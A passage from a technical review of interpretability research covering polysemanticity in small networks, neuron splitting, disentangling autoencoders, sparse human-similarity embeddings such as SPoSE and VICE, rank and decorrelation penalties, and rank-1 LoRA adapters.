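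The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a unit at zero until its input is too large to be plausibly due to interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all the biases at around −1, low enough that no unit was active. A network in that state can't learn, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until units became active, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. This gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried.

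An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well when its strength was right. A penalty that was too strong hurt performance, and one that was too weak left more polysemantic units.

Adding units made the networks more monosemantic. As k grew, the loss fell until there was about one unit per feature and then levelled off, while the number of monosemantic units kept rising. The share of units that were monosemantic peaked at one unit per feature, though Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised it in the widest networks. With the negative starting biases, a large fraction of the units were monosemantic even when k was below 512. Those biases didn't visibly change the loss with 16 to 128 units, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few units for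 the task.

The results count against limiting width, at least in this task. Reducing the number of units from 1,024 towards 512 did not lower the loss and left fewer monosemantic units. Going below 512 raised the loss and reduced the number of monosemantic units further.

The width of the input also affects how many units are monosemantic. The number of monosemantic units began to fall when about 16 features were present at once, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions, and almost none remained when around 128 were present. This fits the theory, in which the width a layer needs depends mainly on how many features are present together. It also suggests that narrowing one layer can make the next layer harder to interpret.

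Adding units increases computation roughly in proportion to k. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by giving the units fixed, random, sparse connections. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

In the most monosemantic trained networks, a typical unit outputs zero until its feature appears to have a strength of about 0.4, and then its output rises with that strength. When a feature has two units, they need not be redundant, because the second makes the estimate more accurate at high strengths.

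A group of polysemantic units remained even in these networks. There were 33 in networks with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Any one of them would be hard to describe alone, but the group can be described briefly as raising every output slightly in proportion to its apparent strength.

The researchers tried several methods but could not find the algorithm used by the most polysemantic networks, even though they had chosen the features themselves. Most polysemantic units in those networks responded to most of the features. The networks they could explain solved the same problem equally well, so this is fairly direct evidence that mixing features makes a computation harder to explain, though it comes from only one team's attempt.

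The results also held when some features were much more common than others, and when the task was to output a different random mixture of the features. In a third task, computing the absolute value of each feature, negative starting biases made networks monosemantic only when combined with a high learning rate or a slow decay. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses in this task.

### Shared units when there is room for every feature

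Two features can end up on the same hidden unit even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. call this *incidental polysemanticity*. Their preliminary account, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many hidden units as features, no biases, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1, so the hidden activations for feature i are its weights wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂, … , wᵢₘ, one for each unit.

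1. Training starts from small random weights, so every feature initially activates every unit a little. By chance, each feature has one unit on which its weight is largest in absolute value.
2. The need to rebuild the input makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, as long as the feature's direction is shorter than 1. The L1 penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same fixed rate λ. Leaving out constants and the other features, a positive weight w changes at the rate (1 − |wᵢ|²)w − λ. If |wᵢ|² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005.
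3. Large weights therefore grow while small ones vanish. The threshold between them (0.1 in this example) rises as training goes on, until the feature has only one unit left. This is usually the unit that was ahead at the start.
4. Any two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature sets off the other's output. The resulting error pushes both weights down until at least one of the features loses the unit.
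5. If the weights have opposite signs, each feature sends a negative number to the other's output, and the ReLU there turns it into zero. There is no error, so nothing in training separates the two features.

The result is the same opposite pair as in the four-feature example, even though the layer has plenty of units. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair ends up sharing a unit with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic units is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched the formula, including the factor of 1/4. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units, so widening the layer is an inefficient way to eliminate them.

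An L1 penalty lines the features up with units, but it also makes permanent some pairings that arose by chance from the starting weights, which complicates the case for using it.

Lecomte et al. report that noise can have a similar effect. This is probably because noise also favors sparse activations. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, found this pattern. A ReLU unit whose input is well below zero outputs zero even with a little noise, so training on noisy data favors keeping most units off. Features can then compete for units much as they do under an L1 penalty.

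It is unclear how often this happens in realistic networks. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the training data. If they sometimes did, opposite pairs would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Opposite pairs also require hidden units that can take negative values, as they can in this model, so a ReLU on the hidden layer would rule them out. The researchers suggest that other harmless pairings could take their place, such as two features that never appear in the same context.

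*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a remedy but does not test it. The remedy is to copy the shared unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer. Each copy may then come to represent one of the features.

### Splitting units without adding connections

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested a related operation. They trained a small dense network with one hidden layer, then replaced each unit with two or four copies and divided its incoming connections among them, so that no two copies of a unit shared an input. Each copy kept the unit's outgoing weights, so the researchers deleted the smallest weights to restore the original number of nonzero weights. They then trained both the split network and the original for the same additional time.

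Their main test is a logic problem. In one version, 32 true-or-false variables form eight groups of four, called *clauses*, and the answer is yes if all four variables in at least one clause are true. Each clause is a feature. A unit can detect a clause by having a positive incoming weight from each of its four variables and a bias negative enough that the unit activates only when all four are true.

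A dense network with eight units got 78.7% of the test cases right, and its weights showed clear detectors for four of the eight clauses. Splitting each unit in two while keeping each clause's inputs together raised accuracy to 99.4%, and all eight detectors became visible. This split requires knowing the clauses in advance, but dividing the inputs at random still raised accuracy to 88.7%.

Kong and colleagues also measured how much the features overlapped, using feature capacity and the average cosine similarity between the units' incoming weights (0 for perpendicular weights, 1 for weights that point the same way). The table gives the results for networks that started with eight units, with the total capacity divided by the number of clauses:

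| | Dense | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per clause, 8 clauses | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Capacity per clause, 32 clauses | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Cosine similarity, 8 clauses | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Cosine similarity, 32 clauses | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Some of this improvement is automatic. Capacities can't add up to more than the number of units, and the total for the dense network with 32 clauses was already 7.7 out of a possible 8. Copies of a unit that share no inputs also have a cosine similarity of zero, whatever they learn. Kong and colleagues' clustering result is more informative. They recovered the true clauses better by clustering the weights of the networks split by clause than those of the dense networks.

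Random splits help because two clauses can interfere in a unit only if all eight of their variables reach it. When each unit receives a random half of the inputs, this happens with probability about 1/2⁸. There are twice as many units, so the expected number of such collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

With random splitting, a unit has only about a 1/16 chance of receiving all four variables of a given clause. By Kong and colleagues' formula, it would take about 41 original units to have a 95% chance that each of eight clauses has at least one unit with all its variables. The experiment had eight original units, so roughly three of the eight clauses probably had no such unit. That may be why random splitting did so much worse than splitting by clause.

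The gains were largest when there were many clauses relative to the number of units. With eight clauses, the gains shrank as Kong and colleagues started from wider networks. With eight units, the gains grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off.

Extra width was not enough by itself. A control network had as many units and nonzero weights as the proper split, but copies of a unit could share some inputs and leave others out. It generally did worse than the proper split, and with many copies per unit it also did worse than the dense network.

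Kong and colleagues then moved to image classification, where nobody knows the true features. In place of clauses, they grouped inputs by the similarity of their weights in the dense network. These are some of the accuracies:

| Task | Units before splitting | Dense | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 4 | 78.6% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), fixed image features | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
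| CIFAR-100, fixed image features | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, image features trained as well | 8 | 1.0% | 42.3% | 14.9% |

Splitting helps very narrow layers a lot but barely helps wide ones. In a five-layer network classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the gain from random splitting was 0.9 percentage points with six units per layer and 0.1 with 16. Random splits usually did as well as grouped ones, which suggests that the groups didn't correspond to real features. The last row of the table is an exception, but the dense network there hadn't learned anything (1% is chance), so it was of little use for choosing groups.

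Nobody checked whether the split units were easier to describe. The image models showed only higher accuracy and lower cosine similarity, so the evidence that less interference makes a network easier to interpret comes from the logic problems, where the clause detectors are visible in the weights.

Sparse connections helped here but hurt in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, which is a little puzzling. One difference is that a clause depends on just four variables, while each of Jermyn and colleagues' features affected all 64 inputs. A unit that received only some of those inputs therefore measured every feature less accurately. But splitting also helped with image features, which probably aren't so neatly divided. It may matter more that Kong and colleagues started with a trained dense network and that the copies of each unit together still covered nearly all its inputs.

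### From known features to large models

The main advantage of these experiments is that they can separate the possible causes of mixed responses. Shi and colleagues point out that when a unit in a language model responds to several features, the responses alone don't show whether the cause is superposition, rotation or an accident of the starting weights. In a small network, researchers can provide enough units for every feature to have its own. When some units still mix features, a shortage of units can be ruled out as the cause.

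The same ambiguity makes it hard to confirm that the small networks resemble large ones. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* suggests that the best way to validate the small networks is to check whether predictions based on them match the polysemanticity seen in real networks. But polysemantic units would appear under all three explanations, so finding them is weak evidence for any one. A better test would be to change the width or training of a larger network and see whether the mixing changes as predicted.

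The phase diagrams don't transfer directly either. Using one requires knowing how many features there are, how often each occurs and how much each contributes to the loss, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model. Most of these experiments also use features that are independent of each other, but features in real text can be correlated, as "Christmas" and "December" are. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat geometric arrangements are at least partly a product of their setup.

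In these studies, a monosemantic unit matches a feature on the researcher's list, so nobody has to work out what the feature is. In a language model, a unit could be perfectly monosemantic and still very hard to describe because people have no words for its feature.

*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open how much of the mixing in real networks comes from a shortage of units and how much from accidents of training. If most of it is accidental, changing a language model's width would improve its interpretability less than these experiments suggest, and changing how it is trained could help more.

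## Training that reduces the total number of dimensions

The most literal way to limit a network's dimensions is to train it with more dimensions than it should need and add a penalty that makes it stop using some of them. Unlike a limit on how many dimensions can be active at once, this leaves the dropped dimensions unused on every input.

### Variational autoencoders

An early example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. Like other autoencoders, it compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. But for each dimension of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a cost for each dimension:

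½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a dimension has μ = 0 and σ = 1 on every input, its penalty is ½(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0. The dimension then carries only noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. For the dimension to carry information, μ has to vary with the input, and σ has to be small enough for the decoder to distinguish the values of μ. Both raise the penalty, which is about 3.8 when μ is 2 and σ is 0.1. So a dimension stays in use only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its penalty.

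*beta-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplied this penalty by a factor β greater than 1. When the encoder and decoder are linear, the code keeps a principal component of the data only if the component's variance is more than β times the variance of the model's output noise. If the components have variances of 10, 3 and 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, the code keeps the first two when β is 1 and only the first when β is 4.

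Higgins and colleagues claimed that a higher β also makes the code *disentangled*, meaning that each remaining dimension varies with a single factor, such as an object's size or position. They tested this on pairs of images of simple shapes, where each pair had one factor in common. A linear classifier identified the shared factor from the codes about 99% of the time, compared with about 62% for an ordinary VAE.

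Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) disputed the general claim in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for any disentangled code with independent dimensions, there are infinitely many others that fit the data equally well but mix all the factors. Rotation gives the simplest example, since a standard normal distribution looks the same from every angle. (The separate noise in each dimension does give training some preference for particular axes, which is probably why beta-VAE works as often as it does.)

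They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. So although the penalty can reduce the number of dimensions, what each remaining dimension means depends partly on the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the disentangled models without labels for the true factors, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret a network whose factors are unknown.

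### Objects placed by human judgements

The best evidence in favour of the proposal comes from psychology. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The third object changes which properties matter, so people might pair a tomato with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown. They collected about 1.45 million judgements on 1,854 objects, roughly 0.13% of all possible triplets.

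Their method, SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them negative. The probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ))

Training adjusts the lists to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with an L1 penalty on all the numbers. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, but many shrank almost to zero, leaving 49. The median object had nonzero values on 14 of the 49. The embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33.3%, and the limit for any model is about 67.3% because people disagree with each other.

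The results were also fairly repeatable, unlike those of Locatello and colleagues. Eleven more runs from different random starting points each produced 47 to 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions matched between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

Zheng and colleagues explain why the L1 penalty removes whole dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are duplicates and two similar objects each score 1 on both. Together the dimensions add 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity. A single dimension on which both objects score √2 also adds 2, but it reduces each object's L1 total from 2 to about 1.41, so the L1 penalty favors merging the duplicates. A penalty on squares would not, because each object's sum of squares stays at 2. A penalty on effective rank would also leave the duplicates in place, because they already point in the same direction and merging them doesn't change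 the rank.

In the full version of the study, which Hebart and colleagues published in 2020, participants labelled most of the 49 dimensions easily and consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red" (Riesenhuber, 2020, *How the mind sees the world*). In a stricter test, people rated objects along a dimension after seeing only example images that scored high and low on it. Their ratings could predict how similar people would judge pairs of objects to be. People therefore understood the dimensions well enough to place objects on them, which requires more than finding a name that fits the top few images.

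According to Riesenhuber, 6 to 11 dimensions per object were enough for 95–99% of the model's performance, and the dimensions needed varied by object. So the embedding is small in its width, its active count and the number of features used per decision.

Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) later developed *VICE*, which prunes dimensions more systematically. It replaces the L1 penalty with a *spike-and-slab prior*, an assumption that each value comes either from a narrow distribution around zero or from a wide one. This pushes small values towards zero while shrinking large ones less. VICE also estimates how uncertain each value is, and deletes any dimension on which five or fewer objects have values clearly above zero. The table compares the two methods on three sets of odd-one-out judgements. A dimension counts as repeatable if its correlation with its best match in each other run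 averages above 0.8.

| Dataset | Dimensions, SPoSE | Dimensions, VICE | Repeatable, SPoSE | Repeatable, VICE | Accuracy, SPoSE | Accuracy, VICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 52 | 44 | 81% | 87% | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Adjectives | 22 | 21 | 72% | 77% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| Food | 16 | 5 | 63% | 87% | 69.8% | 69.3% |

On the food data, VICE reduced the number of dimensions from 16 to 5 and lost almost no accuracy. Some of the five seem to represent fried food, vegetables, fruit and sweetness. Muttenthaler and colleagues infer that VICE is as interpretable as SPoSE from examples like these and from the similarity of the two methods' constraints. But they didn't ask people to name or rate the dimensions, so it is unclear whether the five are easier to understand than the 16.

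There is also no single correct number of dimensions for people's judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a 66-dimensional embedding of the same 1,854 objects, based on 4.7 million judgements. More data can support separate dimensions for finer distinctions. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the five best VICE models had between five and nine dimensions, depending on the settings, but produced nearly the same similarity judgements.

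### Why the dimensions are readable

SPoSE combines a low number of dimensions, sparsity and non-negativity, and it isn't obvious which of these makes the result readable.

Having few dimensions can't be enough by itself to make them interpretable. The model's predictions depend only on dot products between object vectors, which rotation leaves unchanged. A rotated embedding would still have 49 dimensions and would predict people's choices just as well, but a typical dimension would mix food, redness, metal and many other properties.

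The readable SPoSE embedding can also be made more compact. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the published embedding for 128 concepts and needed only 30 components to capture 95% of the variance. Some of the original dimensions may matter little for those particular concepts. Principal components capture the most variance possible for a given number of directions, but they usually mix many of the original dimensions and have both positive and negative values.

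An embedding with few dimensions is quicker to inspect, and removing duplicates saves a reader from describing the same thing twice. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the penalty can also merge dimensions that are similar but distinct. They think a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that seem redundant. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the reader needs the distinctions that merging removes.

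Requiring values to be non-negative prevents dimensions from cancelling each other out, and it rules out storing two features as opposite ends of one dimension. If two objects have nothing in common, their dot product should be zero. When no values are negative, this requires every term in the dot product to be zero, so the objects can't share any dimension. If negative values were allowed, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would also have a dot product of zero, even though both objects use both dimensions.

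Requiring dimensions to be non-negative probably helps make SPoSE readable, but it can also increase the number of dimensions needed. For example, four groups of objects with no similarity between groups need four non-negative dimensions. If negative values were allowed, two dimensions could separate the groups by placing them in opposite pairs, although the groups in each pair would then have a negative similarity instead of none.

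Requiring non-negative values still leaves some freedom to rotate the dimensions. If every object has a moderately positive value on every dimension, a small rotation keeps all the values positive. Sparsity removes much of this freedom, because the L1 total is lower when objects lie near the axes. Sparsity also limits each dimension to some of the objects, which makes it easier to see what those objects share.

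According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the developers of SPoSE "hypothesized" that this combination of positivity and sparsity explains why the dimensions are interpretable. Later work sometimes treats this as settled. For example, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) says the L1 penalty enforces both sparsity and non-negativity, "ensuring" that the dimensions are interpretable. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent negative values, so SPoSE needs a separate constraint for that.

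To test the explanation, researchers would have to remove one constraint at a time and ask people to name the resulting dimensions. Zheng and colleagues varied the strength of the L1 penalty only between 0.007 and 0.01, and chose the value that best predicted people's choices. Sparsity may matter less than they suppose. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* proved that non-negativity and a penalty on squared activity can be enough to make each unit represent at most one factor, at least when there are as many units as factors.

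The data may also be part of the explanation. People made the judgements, perhaps by thinking about properties they could name, so other people might well be able to name the dimensions behind them. A neural network's judgements don't have this advantage.

### The same method applied to trained models

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used VICE to compare people with VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 images. For each of 20 million triplets of these images, they treated the two images whose activations had the largest dot product as the network's chosen pair, and the third as the odd one out. They then fitted an embedding to these choices exactly as they did for people.

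Of the initial 150 dimensions, 70 remained, compared with 68 for people. These 70 captured 84% of the variance in similarity between the network's representations of the images. Linear regression on the original 4,096 activations predicted every dimension with an R² above 0.75, so the dimensions reflect information in the layer.

Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions, and many labels were simple, such as "round", "green" and "food-related". Two members of the research group, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, rated its dimensions as less interpretable than those derived from human judgements. Most of the human dimensions concerned what objects are or what they are for, whereas more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or mixed appearance with meaning. Because the method was the same, the difference supports the idea that SPoSE's dimensions are readable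 partly because people made the judgements.

The labels also fitted the network less well than they seemed to. Mahner and colleagues first checked them with three standard methods: highlighting the parts of an image that mattered for a dimension, generating images that maximised it, and editing properties such as colour and shape. The results mostly agreed with the labels. But when they compared the network's "animal" dimension with the human one, they found animals that scored very low on the network's version, and cages and mesh that scored high. The "string" dimension also responded to thin, curvy objects that were not string.

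One reason may be that the people who chose the labels saw only images from roughly the top third of each dimension's scores. Their labels may therefore fail on new images, as the "belt" label did on new sentences.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues also applied the approach to language models. They collected odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. SPoSE gave 66 dimensions for each model, and these were reportedly very interpretable, with meanings such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The dimensions describe patterns in the models' answers, but the models may not use them to compute those answers.

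None of this made the original networks smaller. Mahner and colleagues pruned a separate embedding, and the VGG-16 layer they studied still has 4,096 units. The results show that a small set of non-negative dimensions can summarise much of a layer's information about similarity, but they don't show that a penalty during VGG-16's own training would have produced readable units.

### Penalties on effective rank

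Some researchers apply a penalty while the network is learning. Patel and colleagues combined an effective-rank penalty with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The combination reduced the number of dimensions by 68–81% on four datasets, at about the same accuracy as dropout alone. In a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, the effective rank fell from 32.0 to 15.7 and accuracy was 99.2%.

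A digit classifier has only ten digits to tell apart, so it may need only a few directions in its later layers. Patel and colleagues present the compact representations as a way to generalise better, and they support this with a theoretical bound on errors. In their summary, they don't claim that the units became easier to explain.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2024) tested a related penalty on language models. The penalty can raise or lower *isotropy*, which is highest when activations vary equally in every direction and lowest when they vary in only one. Lowering it concentrates the activations in fewer directions. Across three models and nine fine-tuning tasks, lowering isotropy tended to improve performance, while raising it hurt performance on nearly all tasks. This goes against a common view in language research that representations should be spread out.

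The penalty is unreliable when computed from a small batch. A batch of 100 activation vectors can have at most 100 nonzero singular values, so a layer can seem to use few directions even when it doesn't. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore combined each batch's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample of about 250,000 activation vectors. Without this correction, performance could drop by as much as 6%. They also estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, but used it only as a measurement. The calculation isn't differentiable, so gradient-based training can't use it directly as a penalty.

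Limiting rank can also make learning much slower. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained eight language models with about two billion parameters each. The models differed only in the rank of the last layer, which turns the final activations into scores for 49,152 possible next tokens. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million training tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion, so it learned around 16 times faster.

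The small rank limits what the last layer can express, but Godey and Artzi argue that it also makes the network harder to train. They prove that even a rank of 2 is enough to give the most likely next token the right probability in every context, to any desired precision. During training, however, the signal for all 49,152 scores has to pass backwards through the same narrow layer before it reaches the rest of the network, and they estimate that 95–99% of the signal, measured by its norm, is lost there. Networks may therefore need more dimensions during training than they need afterwards, which is a reason to prefer pruning after training to a strict limit from the start.

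These three studies judge their limits on dimensions by accuracy, loss or learning speed, which can stay the same when the features are rotated. Rudman and Eickhoff's isotropy score also doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so lowering it doesn't directly make features line up with units.

### The dispute over decorrelation

Other researchers have tried to make units more monosemantic by spreading representations out. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers of which one is preferred. If each row of Z is the activation vector for one input, scaled to length 1, the penalty is

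‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

The entries of ZZᵀ are the cosine similarities between inputs, so the penalty is zero only when the activations for different inputs are all perpendicular. A batch of b inputs would then have b equal singular values and an effective rank of b, the highest possible, whereas a rank penalty is meant to lower the rank.

The penalty improved the models' behaviour. These are the percentages of answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria of each task:

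| Method | Avoiding toxic text | Reframing negative thoughts | Avoiding sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.0 | 45.6 | 11.1 |
| DPO with an L1 penalty | 50.0 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| DPO with decorrelation | 56.0 | 53.3 | 22.2 |

Decorrelation also did best in five of the six comparisons on two other Llama models. The exception was toxicity on Llama 3 8B, where the L1 penalty scored 58% and decorrelation 57%.

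It is much less clear that this made the units more monosemantic. Yan and colleagues used the cosine similarities themselves as a proxy for monosemanticity, counting lower similarity as more monosemantic. Suppose a layer of four units stores four features as (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). All the cosine similarities are zero, so the layer gets a perfect score, yet every unit responds to every feature. Low similarity can indicate that features don't overlap, but not whether a rotation has mixed them across units.

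Their measure of activation sparsity has a similar problem. They used the variance of the activations across units, reasoning that it is high when only a few units are active. But the variance is about 0.19 for (1, 0, 0, 0), which has one active unit, and 0.25 for (½, ½, −½, −½), which has four.

Yan and colleagues also looked at the tokens associated with the most prominent dimensions in different layers. In the last layer of the model trained on the toxicity data, these included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", while tokens from earlier layers made little sense. This is more direct evidence of readability, but it doesn't show what the last layer would have looked like without the penalty, because the layers compared all came from a model that had it.

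Yan and colleagues were responding to Wang, Di and colleagues, who argued in *Learning from Emergence* (2023) that monosemantic neurons limit the performance of large models. Wang and colleagues noticed that switching off a neuron for French raised the loss on French text less in larger models than in smaller ones. They hypothesised that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and they designed a training method to inhibit such neurons.

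To find them quickly, they scored each neuron by how far its current activation z was from its average:

score = (z − average)² / variance

The method treated the most extreme neuron in each batch as the most monosemantic. It replaced that neuron's value with its average and reversed its gradient, so that training reduced the neuron's response and made the rest of the network rely on it less.

This score mostly measures how rarely a neuron activates. If a neuron outputs 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that responds only to French text, on 10% of inputs, scores 9. A neuron that responds to dice on 0.5% of inputs and to poetry on another 0.5% scores 99, even though it is polysemantic. Wang and colleagues chose the score because it needs no labelled features, but without labels it can't show whether a neuron's strong activations have anything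 in common.

The gains were also small. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the average score of the language model BERT rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the largest image model tested rose from 85.1% to 85.2% with tuning and didn't change without it. To check that the method inhibited the neurons, the researchers measured how much a single update lowered the neurons' score. The average drop was 0.013%, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. They attribute the tiny effect to a low learning rate.

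Yan and colleagues challenged the link with model size as well. Using a different measure, based on neurons' input weights and biases, they found that the two larger GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the still larger GPT-Neo 2.7B was less so. They concluded that monosemanticity had no clear relationship with size, and that comparisons between models were unreliable because the models also differ in their training.

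The two sets of performance results don't really contradict each other. Making different inputs produce more distinct activations could help a model learn preferences, and discouraging rare, extreme activations could help another model classify text. Neither result depends on whether the units have one meaning or several.

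## Fine-tuning confined to one or a few dimensions

The penalties described so far act on everything a network represents. A narrower option is to limit only what changes when a trained model learns something new. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight slightly, which in a large model leaves billions of small differences to explain. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a much smaller trainable update. People mostly use adapters to save memory, but the update may also be small enough to study in full.

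### Reading and writing along a few directions

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the output of an adapted layer as

h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

W is the frozen weight matrix, with k inputs and d outputs. The r × k matrix A turns the input x into r numbers, the d × r matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the output, and the constant α sets the strength of that change. If a layer has 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W contains 25 million weights and a rank-1 adapter contains 10,000.

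At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the change in the output is α(a·x)b. The number a·x measures how strongly the input points along the "read" direction a, and the adapter adds the "write" direction b in proportion to that number. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a *steering vector* whose weight depends on the input. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A researcher has one number, a·x, to watch per token for each adapted matrix.

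At higher ranks, the r numbers have no well-defined individual meanings. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the adapter with matrices BM⁻¹ and MA behaves identically while its inner numbers change from Ax to MAx. Suppose r is 2, and the first number z₁ responds to mathematics and the second, z₂, to French. One could store z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, and replace the write directions b₁ and b₂ with (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. The output is still b₁z₁ + b₂z₂, but both numbers now respond to both subjects. This is the same problem that rank penalties have with rotation, except that M can also stretch and shear.

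When r is 1, M is a single nonzero number c, which turns a into ca and b into b/c, so the two directions are fixed except for their length and sign. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers took up rank-1 adapters as an interpretability tool. It also warns that a well-defined direction isn't necessarily interpretable.

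### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested the tool on a complex skill. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One version updated all the weights. The other used rank-1 adapters on seven matrices in every layer, with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model has. These are the scores on three benchmarks:

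| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

(AIME has only 30 problems, so the adapter was three problems behind full fine-tuning.)

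"Rank 1" here means one dimension per matrix. The adapter modifies 192 matrices in the feedforward parts of the network (the MLPs) and 256 in the attention parts, so it produces 448 numbers at every token.

To interpret the adapter's activations, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 excerpts on which each activation was highest. The model wrote a description of at most ten words for each activation and judged whether every excerpt clearly fitted it. It rated 22% of the 448 activations as cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as for a sample of ordinary neurons from the base model. The clearest examples included activations that responded to the word "Wait" and to single-letter variables in mathematics. The adapter's activations related to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning more often than the neurons did.

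Ward and colleagues then fitted a sparse autoencoder to all 448 numbers together. It had eight times as many latents as inputs and used about 16 latents per token. After they removed the inactive latents, roughly 2,000 remained. The same procedure rated 62% of these as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. One latent responded to "is" when it meant equality in a definition, and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

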